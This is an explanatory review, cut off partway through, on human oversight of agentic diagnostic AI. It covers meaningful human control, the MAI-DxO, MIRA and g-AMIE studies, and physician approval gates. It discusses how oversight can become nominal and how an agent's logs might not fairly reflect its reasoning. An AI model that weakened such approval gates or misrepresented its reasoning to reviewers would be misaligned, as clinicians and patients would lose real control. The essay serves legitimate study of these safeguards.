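# Human control and adaptive, agentic AI in clinical diagnosis

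## What human control of a diagnosis means, and what agentic systems change

Medical diagnosis means finding out which condition explains a patient's symptoms, and it rarely happens in one step. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes how physicians repeatedly take histories, order tests and reason over the results until they feel confident enough to settle on a working hypothesis and start treatment. Artificial intelligence (AI) has helped with parts of this work for decades, mostly by answering clinicians' questions. Newer systems can carry out much of the process themselves. They interview the patient, order tests, revise their hypotheses and propose a plan, which raises the questions of how much control people still have over the diagnosis and who is responsible when it is wrong.

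A person controls a diagnosis by making choices along the way. A control point is a moment when a person could change the course of the process, and a diagnosis has five main ones. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a case that illustrates them well: a 72-year-old with chest pain, raised troponin (a blood protein that signals damage to the heart muscle) and an electrocardiogram that does not indicate a specific cause.

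1. What to ask. Earlier heart trouble, or pain that came on suddenly, may never enter the record unless somebody asks about it.
2. What to test. A D-dimer blood test helps to rule out a clot, and a scan can show a tear in the aorta. Tests cost time and money, and some carry risks.
3. Which hypotheses to keep. The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Here it would include a heart attack, a clot in the lung and a torn aorta. A condition that drops off the list early will probably never get the test that would have revealed it.
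4. When to stop. Somebody has to decide that the evidence is good enough to act on.
5. What to tell the patient or do. The blood thinners that treat a clot can be dangerous for a patient with a torn aorta.

Earlier choices limit later ones. A clinician who makes only the fifth choice receives a case that someone or something else has already shaped.

### From decision support to agentic systems

Conventional clinical decision support gives a clinician one output to read. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces its history from the rule-based programs of the 1970s and early 1980s, such as MYCIN for choosing antibiotics, to deep-learning models that learn patterns from images. The techniques changed much more than the clinician's position did. A model takes in an X-ray or laboratory results and returns a label, an alert or a risk score, which the clinician can use or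 ignore. The output may sway the clinician, but the clinician still makes the choice at all five control points.

An agentic system is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and tools based on what it finds. Most current ones are built around a large language model. Dinc and Ardic group the parts of such a system into planning, action, reflection and memory. Planning breaks a goal, such as evaluating a patient with chest pain for a heart attack, into an ordered series of steps, sometimes with branches for different results. Action carries out the steps through other software, for instance by searching the patient's electronic record, retrieving a guideline or running a calculation. Reflection checks the work so far and can flag a missing D-dimer result, two conflicting findings, or a conclusion too uncertain to pass on without a clinician's review. Memory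 keeps the context, from the answers the patient gave ten minutes ago to treatment decisions from earlier visits. The system then plans again using what it has learned.

Dinc and Ardic offer this scheme as a way of looking at agentic systems and acknowledge that nobody has validated it in controlled trials. In the short review *Clinical AI agents*, Ardic (2026) adds that some systems work without memory, and that human oversight is a safeguard for deployment, not part of what makes a system an agent. A system can therefore plan and act without waiting for a doctor unless someone builds in a stop and decides where it goes. One common form is the approval gate, which requires a human to sign off before the system's advice reaches the patient or its order takes effect.

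Autonomous diagnostic programs existed before agentic systems. Fan and colleagues point to one that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, which researchers evaluated in primary care in 2018. That program answered a single question through fixed steps, so its designers had made most of the choices in advance. An agentic system's steps are not fixed in this way. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, conclude that the thing to evaluate may now be a whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions, rather than one model with one output. Such a sequence can pass through all five control points before a person looks at the case. MIRA, built by Ferber and colleagues, does so inside a sealed-off copy of a hospital record system, with a second AI program playing the patient.

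### Two kinds of adaptation

People call these systems "adaptive" in two senses. Within-case adaptation means that the system changes its next question, test or hypothesis in response to one patient's results so far. If a normal D-dimer result makes a clot and a torn aorta less likely, the system ranks both lower and investigates the heart further. Good clinicians do the same, and a diagnostic system that could not would be of little use. Post-deployment change means that the system itself has changed since its release, through a model update, retraining, new tools or stored memory. The same patient giving the same answers might then get different tests in March than in January.

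When a system adapts its inquiry during a case, the path it takes is hard to predict. The clinician who reviews or supervises its work may see a sensible conclusion without knowing which branch the inquiry took or what another branch would have found. Any remedy has to work during the case, by letting the clinician see the steps or interrupt them.

Changes to a system after deployment damage the knowledge that people bring to a case. A hospital tests one version, and its clinicians learn over some months where that version tends to go wrong. An update can make both the test and the experience out of date while the screen looks the same. The hospital needs to know which version is running, who authorised the change and whether anyone has retested the system, because watching a single case more closely will not help much.

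Dinc and Ardic make a similar distinction. They treat responding to intermediate results as part of what an agent does, but warn that continuous adaptation without oversight can make results harder to reproduce and accountability harder to assign. They want changes logged and tied to update policies that people have set beforehand. Memory can involve either kind of adaptation. A system that remembers what a patient said earlier is adapting within the case, but one that carries lessons from one patient to the next has itself changed, even if no engineer has released an update.

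### Oversight and meaningful human control

Human oversight means that a person monitors, reviews or can stop the system's work. A person "in the loop" has to act, for example by signing an order, before the system can go past a certain point. A person "on the loop" watches the system work and can step in. A person in either position may still be unable to affect the outcome. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that having a human there guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

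The idea of meaningful human control came out of this worry, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted humans to remain in control of lethal decisions and morally responsible for them, but nobody had explained in detail what that required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that a human's presence is not enough. A person may be able to influence part of a system but lack the information or options to influence what matters, as when their whole job is to press a button each time a light goes on. Even someone who does help cause the outcome may lack meaningful control if they do not understand what the system can and cannot do.

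Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in the world, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. A system can give correct answers without meeting this condition. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have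 labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A diagnostic system could fail in the same way if it linked a disease to the ward that ordered the scan instead of to anything in the scan. A system that also tracks the clinician's reasons should produce a different plan if a frail patient has refused surgery in advance.

The other condition, tracing, requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who properly understood what it was doing and can answer for the outcome. That person may be responsible because of something they did well before the harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of proper judgement when he crashes and still be responsible, because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, who ought to check beforehand whether the cockpit will let them do what they may have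 to do. A pilot who skips the check can be to blame for what follows. If the fault lies with designers or inspectors the pilot had to rely on, responsibility moves to them. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody had enough control and knowledge to be fairly blamed for a harm.

Meaningful human control requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition) and that its outcomes be traceable to a person who can understand and answer for them. The standard is demanding, but the tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count, which might be those of the operator, the designer or the legislator. Two people can therefore accept the standard and disagree about whether a given system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also concede that a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad ends.

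The question of whose reasons count is harder in medicine because the patient's preferences carry so much weight. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, looked for an answer in 42 health-related publications that use the term and found no robust concept. Twenty-eight of the publications gave it only a paragraph or two. Where the texts named someone as being in control, they usually named clinicians (25 mentions, against five for patients and four for designers), but they named designers 19 times as the people who make control possible. Hille and colleagues therefore suggest distinguishing between enabling control, exercising it and evaluating it. Their search ended in September 2021, before the current generation of language-model agents, but the division still fits, because a clinician cannot exercise control at a point where the designer built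 no way to intervene.

### What "agentic" means to the people who build and use these systems

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how this looks in practice. It is based on interviews of roughly 45 to 60 minutes each, held between August and December 2025, with 20 people in the United States who develop healthcare AI, fit it into clinical work or use it. The participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers spoke of planning, breaking problems into parts, memory and tool use. People closer to the clinic tended to mean automating a workflow with concrete steps. A start-up founder placed systems on a spectrum from passive note-taking to conversation. A fellow in AI ethics and policy would not call most existing products agentic because they are good at only one task. A professor of medicine called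 the term a buzzword and said that whatever language models failed to do in 2024 was promised of agents for 2025, and then of "agentic systems" for 2026.

Participants agreed much more about autonomy. Nearly everyone interviewed said the systems they knew needed continuous human oversight, especially for diagnosis, although vendors advertise autonomous clinical reasoning. One researcher called the systems "0% autonomous". An engineering professor described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators that cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Participants said autonomous diagnosis does not yet work, and one doubted that anyone would ever want to automate diagnosis.

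Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that the confusion over words creates what they call an accountability vacuum, in which developers can say that they sell a tool and hospitals can point to what the vendor promised, while the clinician remains liable. This is their interpretation of what people told them, and they did not follow any case of harm through a hospital or a court.

The sample also leaned towards academic medical centres, technology companies and people with technical backgrounds, with few frontline clinicians and little input from patients or regulators. Two of the study's conclusions seem too strong. The first is that deployed systems work with "decreasing autonomy", which a single round of interviews cannot show. The second is that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings, which is hard to reconcile with the retinopathy program evaluated in primary care years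 earlier. A narrower finding is more secure, that in late 2025 people with first-hand knowledge of these systems described diagnostic tools under near-total oversight. For now, then, the main practical question about control is whether that oversight accomplishes anything.

### How mature the evidence is

Very little research could answer that question directly. Fan and colleagues reviewed studies published between January 2022 and July 2026 and provisionally included 557 that described medical systems carrying out multistep tasks with some agentic mechanism. They sorted the evidence into five levels of maturity:

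- static benchmarks, such as sets of examination questions
- interactive benchmarks and simulated workflows made for agents
- retrospective data, meaning records that hospitals had already collected
- external evaluation, with data from other institutions or independent expert readers
- prospective work in an operating clinical setting, including trials and silent deployment, in which the system runs alongside care

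Most of the evidence on agentic systems comes from benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert assessments. Fan and colleagues conclude that the field has better evidence of technical feasibility than of benefit in care. Ardic finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice, and *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, a separate scoping review, reports that studies rarely measure patient safety or clinical effectiveness.

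The evidence is also limited by what evaluations measure. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 83% of evaluations of agentic AI assessed technical correctness, 30% assessed human-centred factors and 5% assessed behaviour over time. The last figure suggests that researchers have hardly studied how these systems change after deployment. Simulations built on real records do not provide the missing evidence. Ferber and colleagues, who tested MIRA on past emergency cases, call for prospective studies in real care. Their example from live practice, a primary care assistant built by OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health, is not autonomous and only makes suggestions to physicians.

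### Two claims about control

One side holds that agentic systems will strengthen human control of diagnosis. Clinicians work from scattered material, and *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes how an agent could combine records, imaging, genomic data and the medical literature into one profile of the patient over time. With more of the evidence in view, a clinician can make a better choice at every control point. The system can also log its steps, including the guidelines it consulted and the alternatives it rejected, in more detail than a human colleague usually would. Dinc and Ardic expect well-designed agents to take over information-gathering and reduce cognitive load while the clinician keeps the final say. These benefits depend on clinicians spending the time they save on the judgements left to them, and on the log fairly representing how the system reached its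 conclusion. Dinc and Ardic's examples are illustrations, so they cannot show that either condition holds.

The other side thinks that control will erode even though a human stays in place. By the time the overseer opens the case, the system has asked its questions, picked its tests and narrowed the options on the screen. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road* takes its title from a doctor's similar complaint about decision support in general. An overseer without the time or the information to disagree adds little more than a signature, but because that signature has legal weight, the overseer may be blamed for a process they could not control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes the same predicament among people who supervise automated systems and lose the ability to direct them while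 remaining technically in the loop or legally liable. The argument is strongest when the overseer can only accept or reject a finished plan. It is weaker if the overseer has the time and the ability to reopen earlier choices, for instance by having the system ask the patient with chest pain another question.

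## How an adaptive agent chooses questions, tests and a stopping point

An overseer can reopen an earlier choice only if they know roughly how the system made it. Researchers have described two systems in enough detail for readers to follow such choices. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) works through difficult cases from a medical journal, and MIRA works through old emergency department records. Both choose their own questions and tests and decide when to stop. Both also outscored the physicians their developers compared them with, but these results come from simulations in which no patient's care depended on either system.

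### How MAI-DxO works through a case

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The journal selects these cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and its readers normally get the whole story at once. In the test, the system starts with only two or three sentences. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, has not improved on antibiotics. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which it can do only once.

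A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file, including the correct diagnosis. It reveals a finding only when the system asks for it specifically, for example by ordering a complete blood count rather than "blood work". It does not interpret results or give hints. When the system orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the rest of the case and does not mark it as invented. Nori and colleagues first had it answer "not available", but found that whoever was working on the case could tell from this that they had left the expected path. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

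MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays a panel of five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three most likely conditions ranked by probability and updates them after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading conditions.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would tell the panel as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would tell it little.
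- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if its certainty has passed a set threshold. An optional budget tracker estimates the cost of the tests so far and of the next ones, and the panel can cancel an order after seeing the price. Each round of questioning counts as a $300 visit, and the test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

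In a published transcript, the panel changes its leading diagnosis after a test result. A 63-year-old woman is short of breath, and scans have found thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the leading diagnosis is IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause such thickening. The panel orders an inexpensive blood test for the IgG4 antibody, which comes back normal. It then ranks IgG4-related disease third and Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain immune cells, first. Next it orders a needle biopsy of tissue beside the kidney or the aorta, X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test.

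The system adapted within the case as its designers intended, but two details matter for human control. When Dr. Stewardship "approved" the biopsy, the model was approving its own order for an invasive procedure. The gatekeeper, which had access to the answer, also made up the IgG4 result, the biopsy findings and the X-rays. The biopsy showed the cell pattern that the panel had specified as proof of its new theory. Real results are often less clear, and a real patient would have to undergo the biopsy.

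### How the cost of a mistake determines the next test

Researchers have been writing programs for this kind of step-by-step diagnosis since at least the 1960s, when one was built for kidney disease. Nori and colleagues explain that the early systems relied on probability and decision theory, and that few people adopted them because experts had to supply so many probabilities linking findings to diseases. To evaluate a plan, such a system multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the plan's expected loss, and the best plan is the one with the lowest total.

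Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a clot in the lung. A scan finds every clot and has a burden of 5 units, which combines money, radiation and delay. A blood test has a burden of 0.5 units. It is positive for 95% of patients who have a clot (its sensitivity) and negative for 40% of patients who do not (its specificity). These numbers are invented. The agent can scan the patient straight away, or start with the blood test and scan only if the result is positive.

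Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a clot. The blood test detects 95 of them and misses 5. It also comes back positive for 540 of the 900 patients without a clot, so 635 patients in all go on to have a scan. The expected loss per patient is therefore:

Loss from testing first = 0.5 + (0.635 × 5) + (0.005 × the cost of a missed clot)

The last term depends on how bad it is to miss a clot, and the test results cannot supply that number.

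| Plan | Loss if a missed clot costs 100 | Loss if a missed clot costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Blood test first, scan if positive | 4.175 | 5.175 |
| Scan everyone | 5 | 5 |

If a developer sets the penalty for a missed clot at 100, the agent should start with the blood test, which spares 365 of the 1,000 patients a scan but misses 5 clots. If the developer sets it at 300, the agent should scan everyone. The best plan changes at a penalty of 265, even though the patients and the tests stay the same. A clinician who approves the orders one at a time would see a reasonable request in either case and might never learn that it depended on a number someone had chosen.

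The same calculation determines when the agent should stop testing. After a negative blood test, the chance of a clot falls to 5 in 365, or about 1.4%. The expected loss from stopping is then about 1.4 if a missed clot is assigned a loss of 100, and about 4.1 if it is assigned 300. Both are less than the loss assigned to a scan, so the agent should stop. It should scan after a negative result only if the loss from a missed clot is more than 365, in which case the blood test was unnecessary.

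Questions also matter, because the answers change the starting probability of a clot. If a missed clot is scored at 100, scanning immediately becomes the best plan once that probability rises above about 22%, and below about 4% the agent should do neither test. Asking about recent surgery or a swollen leg could move a patient across either threshold. An agent that doesn't ask may therefore order the wrong test even though its reasoning seems sound.

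MAI-DxO puts a price on tests but sets the price of a missed diagnosis only indirectly, through its certainty threshold and budget. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also need to consider risk, discomfort, waiting times and whether a test is available locally. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, one budgeted version diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,396. A version with no budget reached 81.9% at $4,735, and one that combined several panels reached 85.5% at $7,184. Going from the cheapest of these to the most accurate adds about $4,800 per case, or roughly $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. A hospital manager who chose the cheapest version would be deciding, perhaps without realising it, that an additional correct diagnosis was not worth $85,000.

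A smaller experiment comes close to measuring the value of adaptation itself. On 56 cases that the developers had held back, MAI-DxO was 83.9% accurate whether it ordered tests in batches or one at a time. Ordering them one at a time cost $3,991 per case, compared with $5,084 for batches, presumably because each result could make the next test unnecessary. Clinicians who reviewed the set-up still thought batches were more realistic because they spare patients discomfort and repeated waits, neither of which is included in the benchmark's prices.

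### What the comparison with physicians measured

The 2025 study became known for comparing MAI-DxO's 80% accuracy with doctors' 20%. The doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience, 17 of them in primary care. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and had no time limit. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online medical information, because the answers to the cases are online. They attempted only the 56 held-back cases, while the 80% figure covers all 304. This difference does not explain the gap, because MAI-DxO scored slightly higher on those 56 than on the full set.

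*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the study on 22 October 2026, which used OpenAI's newer GPT-5 and added a second set of cases from emergency departments. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), physicians scored 22% on the journal cases without reference materials and 36% with them. The ban on looking things up therefore explains some of the tool's lead over physicians.

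| Version and cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, journal cases | 79.9% (85.5% at maximum accuracy) | 19.9%, without references |
| *Science* 2026, 304 journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% with references, about 22% without |
| *Science* 2026, 325 emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8%, with references |

"Four times more accurate" therefore compares the system with doctors working from memory. When the doctors could use books, they were a little under half as accurate as the system on the journal cases, and the gap was smaller on the emergency cases. These doctors also worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which summarises TechCrunch's coverage, notes that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and that neither took part. In the preprint, Nori and colleagues had already asked whether it is fairer to compare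 the system with one physician or with a hospital's whole range of specialists.

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short, basic prompt got 78.9% of the journal cases right at about $8,400 per case, UA.News reports. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and saved about $3,000, but it did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on the emergency cases. A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach a ceiling, and that the system's purpose is to balance accuracy against cost. Weaker models gained more from MAI-DxO, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rising from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

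This comparison shows how much the panel adds, not how much adaptation adds, because at least in the preprint, the plain models also chose their own questions, tests and stopping point. A hospital could therefore have an adaptive diagnostic agent without buying a product that looks like one, since any capable language model with access to the record and the ordering system could do the same.

The business outlet Inc. Russia reports that the newer GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the journal cases by itself, which is lower than GPT-5's score, but nearly 87% with MAI-DxO. If those figures are right, replacing a model with its successor could make a diagnostic system better or worse, depending on the software around it. MAI-DxO works with models from many companies. Nori and colleagues present this as an advantage because hospitals don't have to keep up with each new release, but it also makes the system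 easy to change after deployment.

The benchmark's journal cases include no patients who are healthy or have a minor condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that is not there. The emergency cases in the *Science* version do not fill this gap, because all those patients were admitted to hospital. The gap matters especially for an agent that orders its own tests, because many patients in ordinary primary care need little or no testing, and a system tuned on rare diseases might investigate them far too much.

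### MIRA and the emergency record

MIRA can take a wider range of actions than MAI-DxO. Ferber and colleagues gave it eleven tools and more than 85,000 options inside its sandboxed patient record. It usually takes a history from the simulated patient, makes a plan, retrieves the physical examination findings already in the record, and revises the plan. It then orders tests, proposes treatment and arranges admission.

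MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 emergency cases. On 311 cases that physicians also attempted, it scored 87.8% and they scored 78.1%. The gap is much narrower than MAI-DxO's, which is unsurprising because the cases cover eight fairly common conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a clot in the lung.

*Nature* published the referees' reports with the paper. The reports concern the first draft, in which the system was called AIDOC, and Ferber and colleagues could respond before publication, so some of the objections may apply less to the final version. Three referees objected to the choice of physicians. Four of the six physicians were residents (doctors still in training), two were subspecialists, and none was a board-certified emergency physician. One of these referees also thought the task suited an AI agent better than a human, because real medicine involves much more than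 working through a record on a screen.

The referees also disagreed with Ferber and colleagues, who took the agent's test orders as evidence of good test selection. In the draft, the agent requested 51.1% of the blood tests documented in the original records, compared with 34.6% for the physicians, and 52.8% of the relevant procedures, compared with 37.0%. The paper's measure for diagnostic tests did penalise requests that went beyond the record, but one referee suggested that the agent might have a lower threshold for testing. In a real hospital, that could waste resources and turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. Another referee pointed out that the score for procedures included no penalty for ordering too many.

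The expected-loss calculation helps explain why the data cannot settle this disagreement. An agent that orders more tests may be correcting for doctors who order too few, or it may be assigning almost no loss to testing. Ferber and colleagues graded both the agent and the physicians against what one academic hospital had done for each patient. A third referee called this care probably good but not necessarily ideal, so a closer match to it does not show that the agent chose the tests the patient needed.

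The simulation also made the inquiry easier than in practice. When the agent ordered a test that the original doctors had not run, the record returned "N/A". Nori and colleagues abandoned this design because it revealed which requests fell outside the documented case. The simulated patient's answers strictly followed the documented history, and one referee argued that this turned history-taking into extracting information from a file. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes mention an important symptom only as they are leaving. Ferber and colleagues had also removed cases with an ambiguous diagnosis. Every patient in the set had been ill enough to admit, so the cases did not test the decision to stop investigating and send someone home, which is a large part of emergency medicine.

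Some of the scoring also looks unfair to the doctors. The draft reported that the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medications and the physicians matched 5.1%. One referee explained that physicians often write "continue home meds", which is good practice but was scored as no matches. The diagnostic scores are more reliable because, although language models from the same family as the agent did the grading, humans had audited the one that graded diagnoses.

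### Care over several visits

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's diagnostic system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each spread over several visits. Actors played the patients. Specialists who did not know which plans came from AMIE judged AMIE's management reasoning to be at least as good as the physicians', and its choices of treatments and investigations to be more precise.

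When a follow-up visit is expected, an agent can stop with a question still open, try a treatment and use the response as evidence. Much of primary care works this way, and it gives a clinician more opportunities to make corrections. However, an early mistake can persist because the agent chooses its questions for the second visit based on its conclusions from the first.

These results also come from simulated care, but testing with real patients has begun. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 in which AMIE took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched the conversations live.

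### Whether the agent's choices limit a later review

The main worry about an overseer coming to a case too late is that the file may lack evidence they need. If the agent never suspected a torn aorta, there will be no scan of the aorta to review, and even a careful, independent clinician with plenty of time may approve the wrong diagnosis. An approval gate, such as the one in a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, does not by itself supply the missing scan.

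In one benchmark case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitiser. The o3 model working alone settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons that a patient might find in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A targeted blood test then supported the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795. A reviewer given o3's file would have seen expensive tests and a plausible theory but no mention of hand sanitiser, and would have had to think of it unprompted.

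Nori and colleagues found a similar pattern among weaker models, which considered fewer conditions and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the others. The resulting case record may look tidy because it contains little that conflicts with the conclusion. A log of the agent's decisions would help a reviewer see which tests the agent rejected, but it could not list a disease the agent never considered.

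Defenders of these systems can reply that doctors' inquiries are narrow too. A senior doctor reviewing a junior colleague's case also depends on what the junior thought to ask. In the preprint, the physicians averaged 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case, and were usually wrong. MIRA's higher share of the recorded blood tests suggests an agent can gather more than a doctor would. A reviewer may well be better off with the agent's file if the realistic alternative is a hurried history.

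This is a good answer to the assumption that a human inquiry would have been complete, but it relies too much on quantity. Used alone, the o3 model spent more than three times as much on tests as the cheapest MAI-DxO version described above and was slightly less accurate. A reviewer needs evidence that separates the likely explanations from one another, and a large file can lack it. The MIRA study also cannot show an agent discovering something doctors had overlooked, because its records contain only the results doctors had already obtained.

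Doctors also have different habits, so a second doctor will sometimes ask what the first forgot, whereas a hospital that uses one model for every patient may miss the same question every time. Dr. Challenger offers some protection. In cases where MAI-DxO and plain o3 disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that the panel often searched for contrary evidence and changed direction while o3 kept its initial hypothesis. But because the same model plays every role on the panel, it can argue against a diagnosis it has already generated, and there is less reason to expect it to supply one it has missed.

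The argument about later review is therefore plausible but largely untested. A direct test would give clinicians an agent's file with a crucial finding missing, then count how many noticed and went back to the patient. The physicians in the MAI-DxO and MIRA studies ran their own inquiries instead. Microsoft's next study will take place in real care at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to UA.News, consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their standard treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Having two inquiries into the same patient should let the researchers see what each one missed, but they will learn less about oversight if the doctors never have to rely on the agent's evidence.

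## Physician approval before advice reaches the patient

An approval gate requires a doctor to sign off on any advice before it reaches the patient, so the doctor must rely on evidence an agent has gathered. Some clinics already have a physician countersign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner or junior doctor proposes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended this arrangement to all the individual medical advice an AI system produces. Their system, g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), is a version of Google's AMIE that may question patients but not advise them. They tested it in simulated consultations with actors and found that the reviewing doctors' changes did not improve the diagnoses in most cases.

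### How g-AMIE's approval gate works

g-AMIE may not tell a patient what condition they probably have, or recommend a treatment, test, referral or change of habits for their particular case. Vedadi and colleagues call both kinds of statement individualized medical advice and reserve them for the physician. Three programs, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, do the work that comes before the physician's review.

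The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text, updating a summary of the case before each reply. It starts by taking a general history. Once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis, or reaches a turn limit, it asks questions meant to distinguish between the leading conditions and revises the differential as the patient answers. It then shows the patient its summary, asks for corrections, takes any last questions and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

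The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times per turn. Vedadi and colleagues added this second check because worried patients press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one. What counts as individual advice is not always clear, even to people. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations and agreed on 80% of them. The underlying model, given the guardrail instructions and some examples, matched the final labels about 96% of the time.

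The third program writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements (objective), likely diagnoses (assessment) and next steps (plan). It summarises the conversation in the first two parts, derives the other two from them, and then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

The physician works from one screen, called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, note and message from left to right. The developers designed it with the help of ten outpatient physicians. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or, if the case needs more information, ask for a follow-up consultation.

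With only these two options, the physician cannot send g-AMIE back with another question, phone the patient or order a blood test before deciding. Several overseers asked for such options in later interviews. The physician has full control over what to tell the patient, but can revisit the earlier choices only by arranging another consultation.

### Sixty simulated consultations

Half of the study's 60 scenarios involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently, and the other half did not. Actors played each patient in three text chats, one with g-AMIE, one with an early-career primary care physician, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message.

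Twenty more experienced primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, then acted as overseers. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had conducted the interview, and the researchers asked them to behave as if they would be responsible for the outcome. A separate group of 19 physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the overseers' decisions.

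| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Scenarios in which edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

The first row depends on a single rater's judgement of each conversation. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, acknowledge this weakness and add that physicians are not used to withholding advice from patients. A doctor who tells an anxious patient what is probably wrong breaks the study's rule but is not necessarily practising bad medicine. None of g-AMIE's conversations definitely contained individual advice, compared with 15% of the physicians' and 5% of the other group's.

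Only 55% of scenarios gave the overseers no clinically significant reason to edit g-AMIE's message, and they changed the plan more often than the message, so the high acceptance rate does not mean that they approved the drafts without scrutiny. Acceptance may have been high partly because the only alternative was a new consultation.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. The two figures come from separate studies, however, and overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those handled by clinicians, probably because its notes were wordier. Real correspondence with patients also gives some reason for caution. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. According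 to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), AI drafts often missed clinical context and could sometimes add editing work.

### What the overseers' edits changed

Of g-AMIE's 60 cases, the overseers' edits improved the differential diagnosis in 4, made it worse in 13 and left its rating unchanged in 43. Their edits improved more of the human clinicians' cases, 12 from the physicians and 10 from the other group.

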